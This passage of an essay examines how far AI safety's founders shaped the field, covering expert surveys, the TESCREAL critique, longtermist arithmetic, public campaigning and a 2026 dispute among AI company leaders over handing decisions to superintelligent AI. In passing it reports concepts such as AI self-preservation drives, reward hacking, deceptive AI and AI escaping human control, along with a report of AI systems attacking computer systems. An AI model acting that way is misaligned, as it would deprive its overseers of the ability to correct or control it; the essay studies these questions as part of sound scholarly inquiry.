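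However, Nanda's team changed direction after a test that others could repeat, and the loss of readable reasoning is a practical problem that has little to do with taste. The leaders seem to have had a large say in what became popular, but they decided when to give it up partly on the basis of evidence.

Conference papers from the next few years should help show how far other researchers follow the two teams. Interpretability and related work fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to about a third in 2025, but both teams' announcements came too late to explain this. If the topic was mainly a fashion, attempts at complete reverse-engineering should now become rarer even at universities, which have no products to monitor. Either way, the influence comes from people who are still active, so it is more like a founder's continuing authority than an inheritance.

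### Kept, changed or dropped

Two of the founders' assumptions combined claims that have since come apart, so each of them takes up two rows here.

| Founders' assumption | Position in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An AI will be a single agent that maximises expected utility | Researchers study agents, often many together, and measure their preferences | Changed |
| Superintelligence will arrive in a sudden jump | Progress was gradual, but many expect automated AI research to speed it up sharply | Changed |
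| Mathematical theory should come before experiment | A few theorists continue; nearly all published work is experimental | Dropped by most |
| Misalignment is a central danger | Companies plan for it and have seen minor cases | Kept |
| Misuse and institutions matter less | Company frameworks give weapons and hacking equal weight, and governance is a large part of the field | Dropped |
| Technical research is the main remedy | It remains the larger part of the field, alongside policy and advocacy | Changed |
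| A small team can do the work | Large companies build the systems and employ many of the researchers | Dropped |

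## Which of the founders' values have survived?

Researchers dropped several of the founders' methods once other methods gave better results. Values may last longer because they are harder to test. No experiment could show, for example, whether extinction is worse than injustice. The founders had unusual views on which harm is worst, how to choose between actions and who should make decisions about AI.

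### Which harm is worst

In a 2002 paper, Bostrom defined existential risk to exclude any disaster that humanity can recover from, however many people it kills. He called the world wars and the great plagues tragic for those affected, but "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole.

Many people still describe the field in these terms. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) quote the Alignment Forum's reason for existing, that misaligned AI "may pose the greatest risk to our civilization that has ever arisen". They argue that safety researchers often endorse a broad definition of their subject, as preventing harm from AI, but in practice treat catastrophes as its main or only concern. The broad definition also goes back to the founding cohort. In 2016, *Concrete Problems* described its subject as "unintended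 and harmful behavior", without setting a minimum level of harm.

The ranking of extinction above other harms has spread beyond the founders. Asked in 2023 about dangers such as surveillance, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that once everyone is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter" (quoted in Silva and Oduro). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had no part in founding AI safety, said that year that machines taking humans' place was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. In September 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported the same fear among people at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies.

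Silva and Oduro object that such a ranking decides whose suffering counts. They draw on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white middle-class man, as though he were humanity. Silva and Oduro think safety researchers make the same substitution when they speak for humanity. In their view, these researchers call a danger to everyone a catastrophe, but call harm that Black people already suffer "bias" and leave it to another field. Silva and Oduro consider anti-Black racism itself catastrophic because it justified slavery and colonialism and still leads Western societies to accept Black deaths. Safety papers almost never discuss race, which fits their argument but doesn't establish the reason for the omission.

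Tegmark's answer implies the reply that extinction would kill Black people too. But by Bostrom's definition, harm to one group is existential only if it also ruins humanity's future. Anyone who always puts existential risk first will therefore never get to group harms that fall short of this.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose changing the definition of AI safety research to research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whatever the size of the harm. This still excludes some work, such as research on who may legitimately hold power over AI. They think a definition should explain what existing safety research has in common, and that using it should help to reduce harm. In their view, a definition limited to catastrophes does badly on the second criterion if it keeps people who study bias or privacy out of policy discussions.

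A well-known case of racial harm supports the founders' worry about machines that optimize a measure which doesn't match what people want. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that American health systems used to identify patients who needed extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's costs as a stand-in for illness. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software rated the Black patients as healthier. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of the patients picked for help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

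A broader definition of AI safety wouldn't determine anyone's priorities, though. A donor could accept that research on bias is AI safety and still give everything to preventing extinction. Many of the people closest to the field's origins and some newcomers have kept the founders' ranking, but AI ethics researchers contest it, and companies now plan for smaller catastrophes as well.

### The charge of eugenics

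Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, trace these values further back. Their 2024 paper groups seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (the hope that humans will spread through space and transform themselves), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. As DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* explains, Gebru and Torres ask why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They argue that the values behind this goal come from Anglo-American eugenics.

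The eugenicists of the early twentieth century wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Later transhumanists hoped people would choose to improve themselves with technology. Gebru and Torres regard this as a second wave of eugenics that includes the Extropians, among them Yudkowsky and Bostrom. In their account, each generation prized intelligence and imagined a better kind of being, most recently a superintelligent machine. The same people believe such a machine could bring paradise or extinction, which gives them a reason to build it before anyone else.

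Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can make a system safe if its uses are undefined, according to Jaiswal's summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025). Engineers can test a bridge because they know what it has to carry. Gebru and Torres want developers to build AI for specific tasks so that they can test it in the same way.

Parts of the genealogy are well supported. The movements shared members, and Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks included "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intellectually gifted people would have more children. He expected other developments to make this irrelevant. In 2023 he apologised for an email he sent to the Extropians list in the 1990s, in which he used a racial slur and wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He repudiated the email and said it did not represent his views, then or now.

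James Hughes, a transhumanist who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh replied in the essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They object that the acronym treats movements with conflicting politics as a single plot and neglects the left-wing tradition of hoping that technology would free people. They were still contesting the acronym in 2025, on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times*. Early eugenics also had supporters across the political spectrum, including many socialists, so one could trace much of modern politics to it in the same way.

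Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that the acronym helps outsiders notice assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share, such as that human minds are not unique and that AI will soon change everything. But people can share these assumptions without sharing an ideology. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen, also on Gebru and Torres's list, thinks that delay costs lives. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who agree on elections and free speech but little else. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) similarly distinguishes the general concept of AI safety from particular conceptions of it. On that view, the criticism applies to one conception, which people can reject while still wanting AI to be safe.

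The genealogy shows how some ideas travelled, but not what today's researchers believe. The nearest evidence is AE Studio's 2024 survey of alignment researchers, which drew mostly on LessWrong readers. Berg and colleagues found that respondents scored low on traditionalism (respect for authority and custom), high on compassion (care for the vulnerable and fairness) and spread around the middle on liberty. Respondents also overestimated by about 2.5 times how much their colleagues valued high intelligence. That belief, though exaggerated, could still affect whom they hire. None of these answers concerns race or heredity, so it is unproven whether eugenic attitudes survived.

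### How much the far future counts

The founders mostly weighed actions by their expected consequences. In a 2013 paper Bostrom assumed, as a cautious estimate, that at least 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future if humanity survives. The expected number of lives saved by preventing extinction is then

expected lives saved = reduction in the chance of extinction × lives at stake

Bostrom calculated that cutting the chance of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Torres objects that people could use such high stakes to justify almost any harm to those now alive.

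Brennan replies that worrying about AI doesn't require any of this. People who fear advanced AI generally expect it within decades, so they are worried about themselves and their children. In Brennan's view, Torres and the longtermists disagree about how likely AI is to kill everyone soon, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". Carl Shulman, who worked at FHI, argued similarly in a 2021 interview that governments' ordinary cost-benefit tests would already justify much more work on existential risk.

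The arithmetic supports them when the risk is large. There are about 8 billion people alive now.

| Reduction in the chance of extinction | Expected lives saved, counting people alive now | Expected lives saved, using Bostrom's 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 80 million | 100 trillion |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 10 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | 100 million |

Whether donors count future people still affects how they compare particular grants. Charities that hand out malaria nets save a life for roughly $5,000, so $10 million would save about 2,000 people. To save as many people alive now, in expectation, a $10 million AI safety grant would have to reduce the chance of extinction by one in 4 million. If the future people in Bostrom's estimate count equally, a reduction of one in 5 trillion is enough. Nobody can measure such small changes, so a longtermist can defend almost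 any grant that might help a little, while someone who counts only the living needs a reason to expect a larger effect.

Brennan argues that hardly anyone follows the reasoning to its extreme in practice. Philosophers usually treat it as a paradox when a tiny chance of an enormous benefit seems to justify killing people, and effective altruists speak of "getting off the crazy train" when an argument leads to an intolerable conclusion. Large funders also divide their money between helping present and future people. Brennan admits that people find it hard to say why they stop following an argument at one point rather than the next.

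AE Studio's companion survey of about 250 active effective altruists found them divided on longtermism. About 30% agreed that the movement's shift towards longtermist causes was positive, and 35% disagreed. About a quarter wanted those causes to be the movement's main focus, and 45% didn't. Respondents overestimated how much other respondents supported longtermism.

Rethink Priorities, a research group with a larger survey of effective altruists, argued that the movement was split into two camps rather than lukewarm. In its data, the most involved people put AI risk and engineered pandemics ahead of global poverty and animal welfare, while less involved people leaned towards poverty. The two surveys also asked different questions, and a person may find every cause promising but still give most of the money to one. In any case, many effective altruists don't work on AI.

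Berg and colleagues report that more than 70% of the alignment researchers they surveyed discount the future very little, a result they thought natural for longtermists. But the questionnaire they used is about money over weeks or months, so it reveals little about how much someone cares about people born in a million years. A typical item offers $55 today or $75 in 61 days, and choosing to wait indicates a lower discount rate.

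More than 60% of the same researchers supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically, though most didn't expect AGI within five years. They could favour a pause to protect people alive today or future generations, so their answers don't show what motivates them.

Longtermism has weakened as the justification for AI safety, because people who expect danger soon don't need it. The most involved effective altruists still strongly support longtermism. Weighing actions by their expected consequences has lasted better, since Brennan and Shulman rely on it too.

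### From quiet experts to public campaigns

The founders wanted AI to benefit everyone, but they seldom proposed asking the public what it wanted. In 2004 Yudkowsky suggested that a superhuman AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and then act on it. A few programmers would build the AI that interpreted the public's wishes.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (spring 2026) argues that the field "excluded the public by design". Its members thought a small group of very clever people could solve the problem, and preferred long blog posts and private meetings with policymakers to popular campaigns. They also feared that publicity would start a race to build the technology. The fear was reasonable, since Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* helped inspire the founding of OpenAI.

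The founders published most of their arguments where anyone could read them, so "by design" is a little too strong, but they made much less effort to organise voters. Insiders have made similar complaints. Around 2024, an interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts about the field's mistakes, and common answers were too much theoretical argument and too much insularity. Ngo thought the field had concentrated on fundraising and back-room deals and neglected its public image. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, said people would be suspicious if the three biggest oil companies had all been founded by people worried about climate change.

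Some of the founders have since changed course. Yudkowsky called for a halt to advanced AI in *TIME* magazine in 2023, and he and Nate Soares published a popular book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In February 2026 they met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices, and the next month Soares spoke at a San Francisco protest called Stop the AI Race. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended, mostly men and nearly all white, so the campaign had not yet attracted a very different public.

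Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a mass movement. He argues that the field's main strengths are its credibility as a source of expertise and the public's mild support for regulation, and that a clumsy campaign could damage both. He also worries that campaigners might drop the risk of extinction in favour of causes that draw crowds, such as blocking data centres. A 2025 poll gives some support to this concern, since extinction ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group.

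Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and will listen to whichever organised groups turn up. People worried about jobs, surveillance and their children could be allies, because they too object to a few companies having so much power.

Violence has made the choice harder. In April 2026 police arrested a man over a firebomb attack on Sam Altman's house. He had reportedly posted in the public chat of the campaign group PauseAI, which condemned the attack. Transformer argues that political organising gives angry people an alternative to violence, and that decades of climate campaigning didn't produce comparable attacks on oil executives. One case can't show whether campaigning makes violence more or less likely.

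### Handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, company leaders argued about whether people should keep making the decisions at all. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios), reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, do so safely instead of fighting to keep control. The argument resembles the one for self-driving cars, which is that refusing them seems irrational or even unethical if they demonstrably save more lives.

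Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei said people would really want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

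Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He compared the question to autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it made decisions more efficiently. He also said the Axios article confused AI governing society with AI completing a task such as designing a drug. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks.

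Rivals had already argued for human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman then proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Amodei accused unnamed competitors of using such phrases for commercial and political advantage while building much the same products. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him.

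The public positions are close, since all these leaders reject handing society over to machines. It is harder to tell what their employees think. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, told Mills that the expectation of a handover was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, but that only some people there welcomed it. In a lecture covered by The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people agreed because they thought it inevitable, not good. The employee of a large AI company described in Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) also saw no alternative to rule by a benevolent AI, though it was "not my preferred outcome". Mills relied on unnamed sources and Ball works for a competitor, so there is fair evidence that many people expect a handover and weaker evidence that many want one.

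Both sides of the dispute have precedents among the founders, who feared losing control of AI but also imagined entrusting the future to a machine with the right goals. The idea that experts should work quietly has weakened, and Yudkowsky himself now campaigns in public. People still disagree about whether a small group may decide for everyone. Torres (2026) objects in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* that AI companies deploy dangerous technology without the public's consent. The companies still write their own safety frameworks, but this practice may not come from the founders, because companies in most industries decide what to build unless a law stops them.

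## Would people from other backgrounds have reached the same ideas?

Many of the founders' beliefs are still common in AI safety, but beliefs can last without a founder effect. The subject may lead most people who study it to the same conclusions. Evidence may have favoured those beliefs, employers and conferences may have rewarded them, or newcomers may have held them before they joined. The best way to check these explanations is to study people who had little to do with the founders.

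### Earlier statements of the problem

The mathematician Alan Turing gave a talk on BBC radio in 1951, half a century before the Singularity Institute opened. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he disputed the common view that nobody can make a machine think. Information Age quotes his conclusion that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals), described the problem more precisely. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned that machines may act too fast for people to correct them, so people should give them the right purpose at the start. *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a post on LessWrong, quotes his example of a machine that plans wars. If its rules for victory differ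 from what the country wants, it may "win a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing national survival. The LessWrong user who wrote the post was struck by how closely this matched the forum's own discussions.

I. J. Good's 1965 paper on the intelligence explosion contained a similar warning. He thought that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

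The three men knew of one another's work. Turing and Good had been colleagues at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, and Wiener had met Turing in 1947. Turing also credited the idea of machines in control to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. Butler first wrote about machines overtaking people while he was a sheep farmer in New Zealand, so at least the broad fear occurred to someone with no training in computing.

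The founders of AI safety inherited some of these early ideas. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* quotes Good, and *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces the field's thinking about existential risk to cybernetics as well as transhumanism. The early statements show that people could have the idea without being Extropians, but they can't show that a separate group would have reached the founders' more specific beliefs, such as the need for mathematical theory before experiments.

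Turing, Wiener and Good were all mathematicians, so their views reveal little about what a lawyer or a sociologist would have concluded. Technical training didn't always lead to the same view. Wiener used Arthur Samuel's draughts-playing program as an example of a machine that could beat its maker. Samuel, a pioneer of machine learning, published a refutation the same year, arguing that a machine has no will of its own and only carries out people's intentions.

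Having the idea was also much easier than getting people to work on it. Hardly anyone researched how to control superhuman machines in the 35 years between Good's paper and the founding of the Singularity Institute. The founders' most distinctive contribution may have been organising the work, which a different group might have done differently.

### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, are the best-known converts to concern about AI risk. They built their careers independently of the rationalist community and effective altruism. Both had thought human-level AI was decades away, but they changed their minds in 2023 after seeing what systems such as GPT-4 could do, and began to warn that AI might cause human extinction.

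But Hinton and Bengio had both met the founders' arguments years earlier. In 2015 *The New Yorker* reported that Hinton told Bostrom at a meeting in London that he didn't expect such AI before 2070 and worried that governments would use it to terrorise people. In 2019 Bengio, Stuart Russell and LeCun debated whether AI could ever learn human values, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*.

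Hinton and Bengio didn't discover the problem independently, since they had heard the arguments for years. But they do seem to have judged it independently, because they acted on those arguments only after the technology changed. LeCun had the same training and saw the same systems but still puts the risk at practically zero, so even three people this similar didn't all reach the founders' conclusion.

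### What other AI researchers think

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in any of six leading AI conferences and journals for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. After reading Russell's summary of the alignment problem, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. But respondents didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on than other problems in AI.

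Someone with no connection to the founders can evidently take their main worry seriously. But AI Impacts, the Berkeley group behind the survey, has close ties to the founders' community and chose the questions. Some people may also give a number only because a survey asks for one. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he doubted most respondents had analyzed the risk carefully. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that wording greatly affects the answers. In a related study, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked.

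The median answer was 9% among respondents who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it. An appendix table suggests a much wider gap on a similar question, but it conflicts with the paper's other figures. As with the 2022 survey, it is unclear whether more thought led to higher answers or higher answers led to more thought.

An open-ended survey question produced rather different results. In summer 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked 4,260 researchers to say in their own words what one thing worried them most about AI (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026).

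| Greatest worry about AI | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

The two surveys are compatible, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fake news. Together they suggest that many AI researchers will accept the founders' worry when someone describes it, but few would have put it first. Even the 3.4% may be too high as an estimate of what people would think on their own, because by 2024 newspapers had been reporting warnings of extinction for over a year. O'Donovan and colleagues analysed answers from only about 4% of the people they invited, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer.

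In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics in machine learning, on whether they knew the founders' concepts. Of these, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to Omohundro's argument about why AI systems would protect themselves. Yet 51% agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Since 63% and 51% add up to 114%, at least 14% of the sample must have accepted a version of the conclusion without knowing the concept.

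Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the averages:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation and control drives | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
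| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The groups differ least on the most theoretical of these claims, and far more on whether current methods will lead to very capable AI and whether people could switch it off. But the study included only about ten safety researchers, and most came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded it.

Field suggests that many sceptics simply don't know the literature, but the data give this limited support. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that people overstate the risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation. When Field gave respondents a short text to read, their opinions hardly changed.

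Longer conversations may persuade more people. Field took the statements from interviews that Vael Gates conducted in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Gates put the arguments to 97 machine learning researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to two leading conferences. 41% had heard of AI alignment. At some point in the conversation, 55 accepted the argument that highly intelligent systems would not do exactly what their designers intended and that this was dangerous. Thirty of those 55 had never heard of AI alignment.

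Others replied that developers would test such systems before release, that ordinary progress would solve the problem, or that people have alignment problems too. Seventeen thought misuse was a bigger danger. About half of those who answered a follow-up question five or six months later said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% had done something new at work because of it.

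These figures may overstate agreement, because the analysis counts anyone who accepted the argument at any point, even if they also rejected it. One person also sorted most of the answers, with little checking. Still, the interviews are good evidence that the argument can convince machine learning researchers who know nothing of the community. They are weaker evidence that such people would have thought of it themselves, since Gates presented it to them. 90% of the interviewees were men in machine learning, so the study, like the examples of Turing, Wiener and Good, doesn't show whether people from other backgrounds would have reached the same ideas. Nobody has run a comparable study with lawyers, historians or safety engineers.

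### Did the founders' ideas win because they were right?

After attending an effective altruism conference in 2015, a journalist worried that speculation about a technology that didn't exist would distract the movement from helping the poor. Eleven years later the journalist, who now works for Coefficient Giving, admitted having been badly wrong and expressed much more trust in the people who had predicted powerful AI. The journalist thinks computer scientists, banks and insurers had ignored the possibility of powerful AI because they were worse at prediction than outsiders assumed.

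Several later forecasts support this argument. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined forecasters whose views are fairly common in the AI safety community. Half expected machines to match people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Their median predictions of AI's 2025 scores on benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate.

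Mainstream opinion has also moved towards the founders' view of how fast AI will advance. In 2016 AI researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061. That date had shifted by only one year in 2022, but in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, it moved up to 2047. The researchers' estimates of extinction risk did not rise, as Grace and colleagues found medians of 5% and 10% in 2022 and the same two figures in 2023.

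The founders' record of predicting AI progress doesn't settle whether they were right about its dangers. One critic of the journalist's argument also questioned how much influence they had. The critic argued that *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had spread the idea of dangerous machines long before the field existed, and that companies would have studied how their models work anyway because customers dislike systems that nobody can explain. The critic conceded that the safety community had been right about how fast AI would improve. But the journalist also mentions that the Extropians' predictions went badly wrong in at least some cases, so judging that community only by its greatest success would overrate its judgement.

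If researchers in the field base their beliefs on evidence, good news should reduce their fear just as bad news increases it. Good news did reduce some researchers' fear around the start of 2026. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Using the midpoints of those ranges, the change is justified if the new evidence is about 12 times as likely in a world where humanity survives as in one where it doesn't.

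Transformer gives several reasons for the new optimism. Language models learn a good deal about human values from their training text, whereas the game-playing systems of the 2010s learned by trial and error. Progress has come in small steps, so researchers can fail and try again. Using weaker models to supervise stronger ones has also worked better than Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected.

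Others think the hard part is still to come. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet. Russell thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. The optimists also changed their estimates before Anthropic reported in late 2026 that AI systems had attacked real computer systems.

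These disagreements are hard to explain as loyalty to a founding doctrine, since people with similar backgrounds changed their views substantially in response to experience. But such changes can be hard to see if the people who become less worried leave. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, another of the optimists, left his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. Suppose five researchers put the risk at 40% and five put it at 6%, for an average of 23%. If two of the optimists leave, the average among the rest rises to about 27%, although nobody has become more worried. The field's views could therefore stay close to its founders' because people who are reassured by the evidence leave.

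Researchers can also use evidence to choose only among ideas that somebody has proposed. If nobody in the early field thought like a safety engineer, twenty years of results could show which of the founders' methods worked best, but not whether an engineer's methods would have worked better.

### What companies and conferences reward

Incentives could have produced much of today's field no matter who founded it. A company can't sell a chatbot that ignores instructions or helps users make weapons, so it will pay for research on alignment training and red-teaming. Doctoral students need to publish papers, and reviewers at machine learning conferences like measurable results.

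The founders' worries had to change to fit this system. Roytburg and Miller link three of the problems in *Concrete Problems* to older fears: side effects to Bostrom's paperclip machine, reward hacking to Yudkowsky's deceptive AI, and scalable oversight to the supervision of a superintelligence. Once a problem was restated this way, researchers could publish on it without sharing the fear behind it. They might have reached some of these problems without the founders, since the program that rode its bicycle in circles in 1998 was already an example of reward hacking.

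The growth of AI research as a whole explains little of the rise in safety papers. The ten conferences that Silva and Oduro studied accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025. If safety had kept its 2020 share, there would have been about 99 safety papers in 2025 instead of 1,282. Money and jobs are obvious possible reasons why safety became more attractive than the rest of AI. Silva and Oduro argue that companies' safety frameworks determine which tests people build, and that these tests influence which research can get funded and published.

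Most of the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues thought technology companies play too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. More than three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the result partly reflects how outsiders see these companies.

Incentives explain the field's current methods well but its beginnings poorly, since someone motivated by a career was unlikely to choose the subject in the 2000s. The later influence of incentives is also hard to separate from that of the founders, because people from the founding cohort helped start or fund the companies that now do much of the hiring. If other people had founded these companies, they would still want products that follow instructions, but they might not have hired teams to study whether a model is secretly working against its developers.

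### Why LessWrong found an audience

Effective altruists have argued about self-selection too. One participant on the EA Forum noticed that many effective altruists know more about cognitive biases than about why the Industrial Revolution began in Europe rather than China. Many also agree on Newcomb's problem, in which a nearly infallible predictor offers you an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box that contains $1 million only if it predicted that you would leave the open box behind. Most would take only the closed box, which philosophers call one-boxing.

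Another participant asked whether founder effects from LessWrong explained the pattern. The first participant replied that they probably did, but that this was no reason to think such knowledge and opinions helped the community reach its goals. A third objected that the founder effects themselves needed explaining, asking "why was LessWrong a viable project / Eliezer a viable founder?"

This objection is serious because most forums fail, and a founder succeeds partly by having tastes that many readers already share. If Yudkowsky had never written anything, the same readers might have gathered around someone similar. The traits that attracted them, such as a fondness for puzzles about reasoning, would then have been common in the field anyway.

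A taste for abstract puzzles explains why people would discuss Newcomb's problem, but not why they would agree on the answer. In a large 2020 survey of academic philosophers, 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking only one. Yudkowsky had argued at length for one-boxing and built a theory of decision-making around it. His readers' agreement with him is better explained by his influence than by their taste for puzzles, though some may have joined the group because they already agreed.

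Self-selection can be strong. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk. Before the event, when the speakers could not yet have influenced the audience, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was about 50%. When Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers a similar question two years earlier, the median was 5%.

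In the survey by Grace and colleagues, about one respondent in ten gave at least a 25% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. If the same was true of everyone who might have come to the event, these worried people would have to be at least nine times as likely as the others to attend to make up half the audience. This is only a rough estimate of how strong the selection was, because the survey respondents and the audience differ in other ways and opinion may have shifted between the survey and the event. It is close to the tenfold preference in the invented example of self-selected founders.

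### Groups that began elsewhere

People with other training have sometimes defined AI safety around different problems from the founders'. Wang compares two American policy documents. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the sociologist Alondra Nelson helped to lead, treats safety much as conventional safety engineers do. Its recommendations include limits on the use of data, independent audits and protection against discrimination. California's bill SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored, concentrated on models that could cause mass casualties or huge financial losses, so a system could satisfy one document and fail the other.

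In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh surveyed peer-reviewed research on AI safety and found that it dealt with many kinds of risk throughout the life of an AI system. They argue that this contradicts the common picture of AI safety as mainly about extinction. The finding also suggests that the subject can lead researchers to problems other than the one the founders chose.

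China is the most useful comparison because it has large AI companies, its own regulators and few links to the Extropians or early LessWrong. In *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), researchers at China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company, tested two DeepSeek models with CHiSafetyBench, a Chinese-language benchmark, because most earlier safety tests had been in English. The benchmark's categories include discrimination, violations of official values, commercial offences and breaches of people's rights, but not AI escaping human control.

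These researchers weren't choosing their problem freely either. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required public AI services to keep their output in line with "core socialist values", and the benchmark's categories follow a national standard. The state's incentives explain the choice at least as well as the researchers' backgrounds do.

Chinese researchers have also worried about superhuman AI. In 2018 the computer scientist Zhou Zhihua argued that nobody should try to build AI with a mind of its own. The Beijing AI Principles of 2019 called for research on the risks of superintelligence. But a Chinese translation of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been on sale since 2015, so neither is clear evidence of independent discovery.

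Later contacts were closer. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes work on AI safety, was previously affiliated with FHI's governance programme. In 2023, researchers at Peking University led a long survey of alignment research, written with colleagues in Britain and the United States. Field used it as a source for the community's technical terms.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that Chinese companies acknowledge tests for dangerous capabilities but haven't adopted them systematically. It also cites an observation that Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk evaluations are becoming more like American and British ones. The laboratory wrote its 2025 risk framework with Concordia AI, so the similarity is more likely to come from borrowing than from coincidence. But laboratories also copy methods because they work,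 so borrowing doesn't prove a founder effect.

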